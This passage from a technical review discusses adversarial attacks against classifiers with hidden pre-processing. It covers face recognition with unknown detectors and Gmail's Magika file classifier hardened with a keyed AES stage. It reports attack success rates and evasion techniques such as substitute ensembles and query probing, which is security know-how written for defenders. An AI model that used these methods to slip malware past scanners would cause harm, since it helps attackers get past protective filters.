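A face-recognition system finds, crops and resizes the face in a photograph before a network compares it with stored faces. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the recognition network but not the pre-processing, much as Rakin and colleagues had proposed. The attacker might be someone who wants to stop others from identifying their photographs.

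The study used seven face detectors, three attacks and 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The next table shows how often one attack, LowKey, succeeded when it prepared the perturbation with one detector and the system used the same detector or a different one.

| Attacker's detector | System's detector | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | 100% |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | 99% |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 66% |
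| Dlib | OpenCV | 23% |
| CenterFace | OpenCV | 22% |

The protection varied greatly with the choice of detector. MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces in similar ways, so not knowing which one the system used hardly hindered the attacker. With CenterFace and OpenCV, the mismatch reduced attack success by 78 percentage points.

Croft and colleagues also varied the resizing method and found that it had little effect on the attacks. This result is more relevant to tanh and quantisation than a change of crop is, because tanh and quantisation leave every pixel in place, and resizing methods roughly do the same when the crop is fixed. A different crop moves the whole face, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the features it targets.

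An attacker who doesn't know the crop can prepare for several possible crops. Croft and colleagues averaged the attack's loss over different detectors and resizing methods. Against a system using OpenCV, this raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90%, and the other two attacks' rates from 69% to 89% and from 84% to 90%.

These gains may be overstated. The attack was prepared using detectors from the same set as the test, so the system's own detector could be among them. Croft and colleagues also didn't report whether averaging would raise the success rates of the weakest attacks, which were 22% and 23%.

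### A secret key in Gmail

Nasr and colleagues tested hidden pre-processing in Gmail, which checks attachments for malware with several specialised scanners. A small neural network called Magika helps to decide which scanner each file goes to. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another kind of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that can't recognise the malware in it. Google had published Magika's weights, so an attacker had white-box access to it.

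Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. The researchers first tried shifting the positions it reads from by up to a few hundred bytes and keeping the new positions secret. An attack prepared on one substitute network did much worse against the shifted version. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions, the success rate rose above 90%. The attacker needed fewer substitutes after narrowing down the positions by sending test files and observing the answers.

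Nasr and colleagues then used a keyed transformation based on AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes over several rounds. They applied only one round because more rounds sharply reduced the network's accuracy. The attacker knew the method but not the key, and trained 512 substitutes with other keys.

| Magika version | Attacker's position | Bytes changed | Attack success |
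|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | Has the weights | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained, no hidden stage | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| One AES round with a secret key | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

Comparing the first and last rows doesn't isolate the effect of the key, because only the first attacker had the weights. The key still seems to have helped, since the last attack achieved less than the one in the second row despite using far more substitutes and changing five times as many bytes. Some of the remaining 20% may be ordinary mistakes, because changing many bytes at random also causes misclassifications.

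The keyed version makes attacks harder to transfer from the public network to the private one. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with white-box access, or with enough queries to the real system, could still get past it. Google has deployed the keyed version in Gmail, where it adds less than a microsecond per file.

It's unclear whether the method would work for images. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it succeeds because different file types have very different patterns, and warn that it could reduce accuracy too much on harder tasks. The type of perturbation matters too. An attacker who changes 50 bytes leaves at least 46 of the 96 blocks that Magika reads intact. But an l-infinity budget lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, and a cipher would turn those into large changes in every block. Even faint random noise might then make the picture unrecognisable to the classifier.

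A defender also has to plan for the secret getting out. With a keyed stage, the defender can choose a new key, but must then retrain the network on the new output. This is practical for an email service that runs on the provider's own computers. It's harder for chips in cars, where an attacker who learns the function from one car makes every car with the same key vulnerable.
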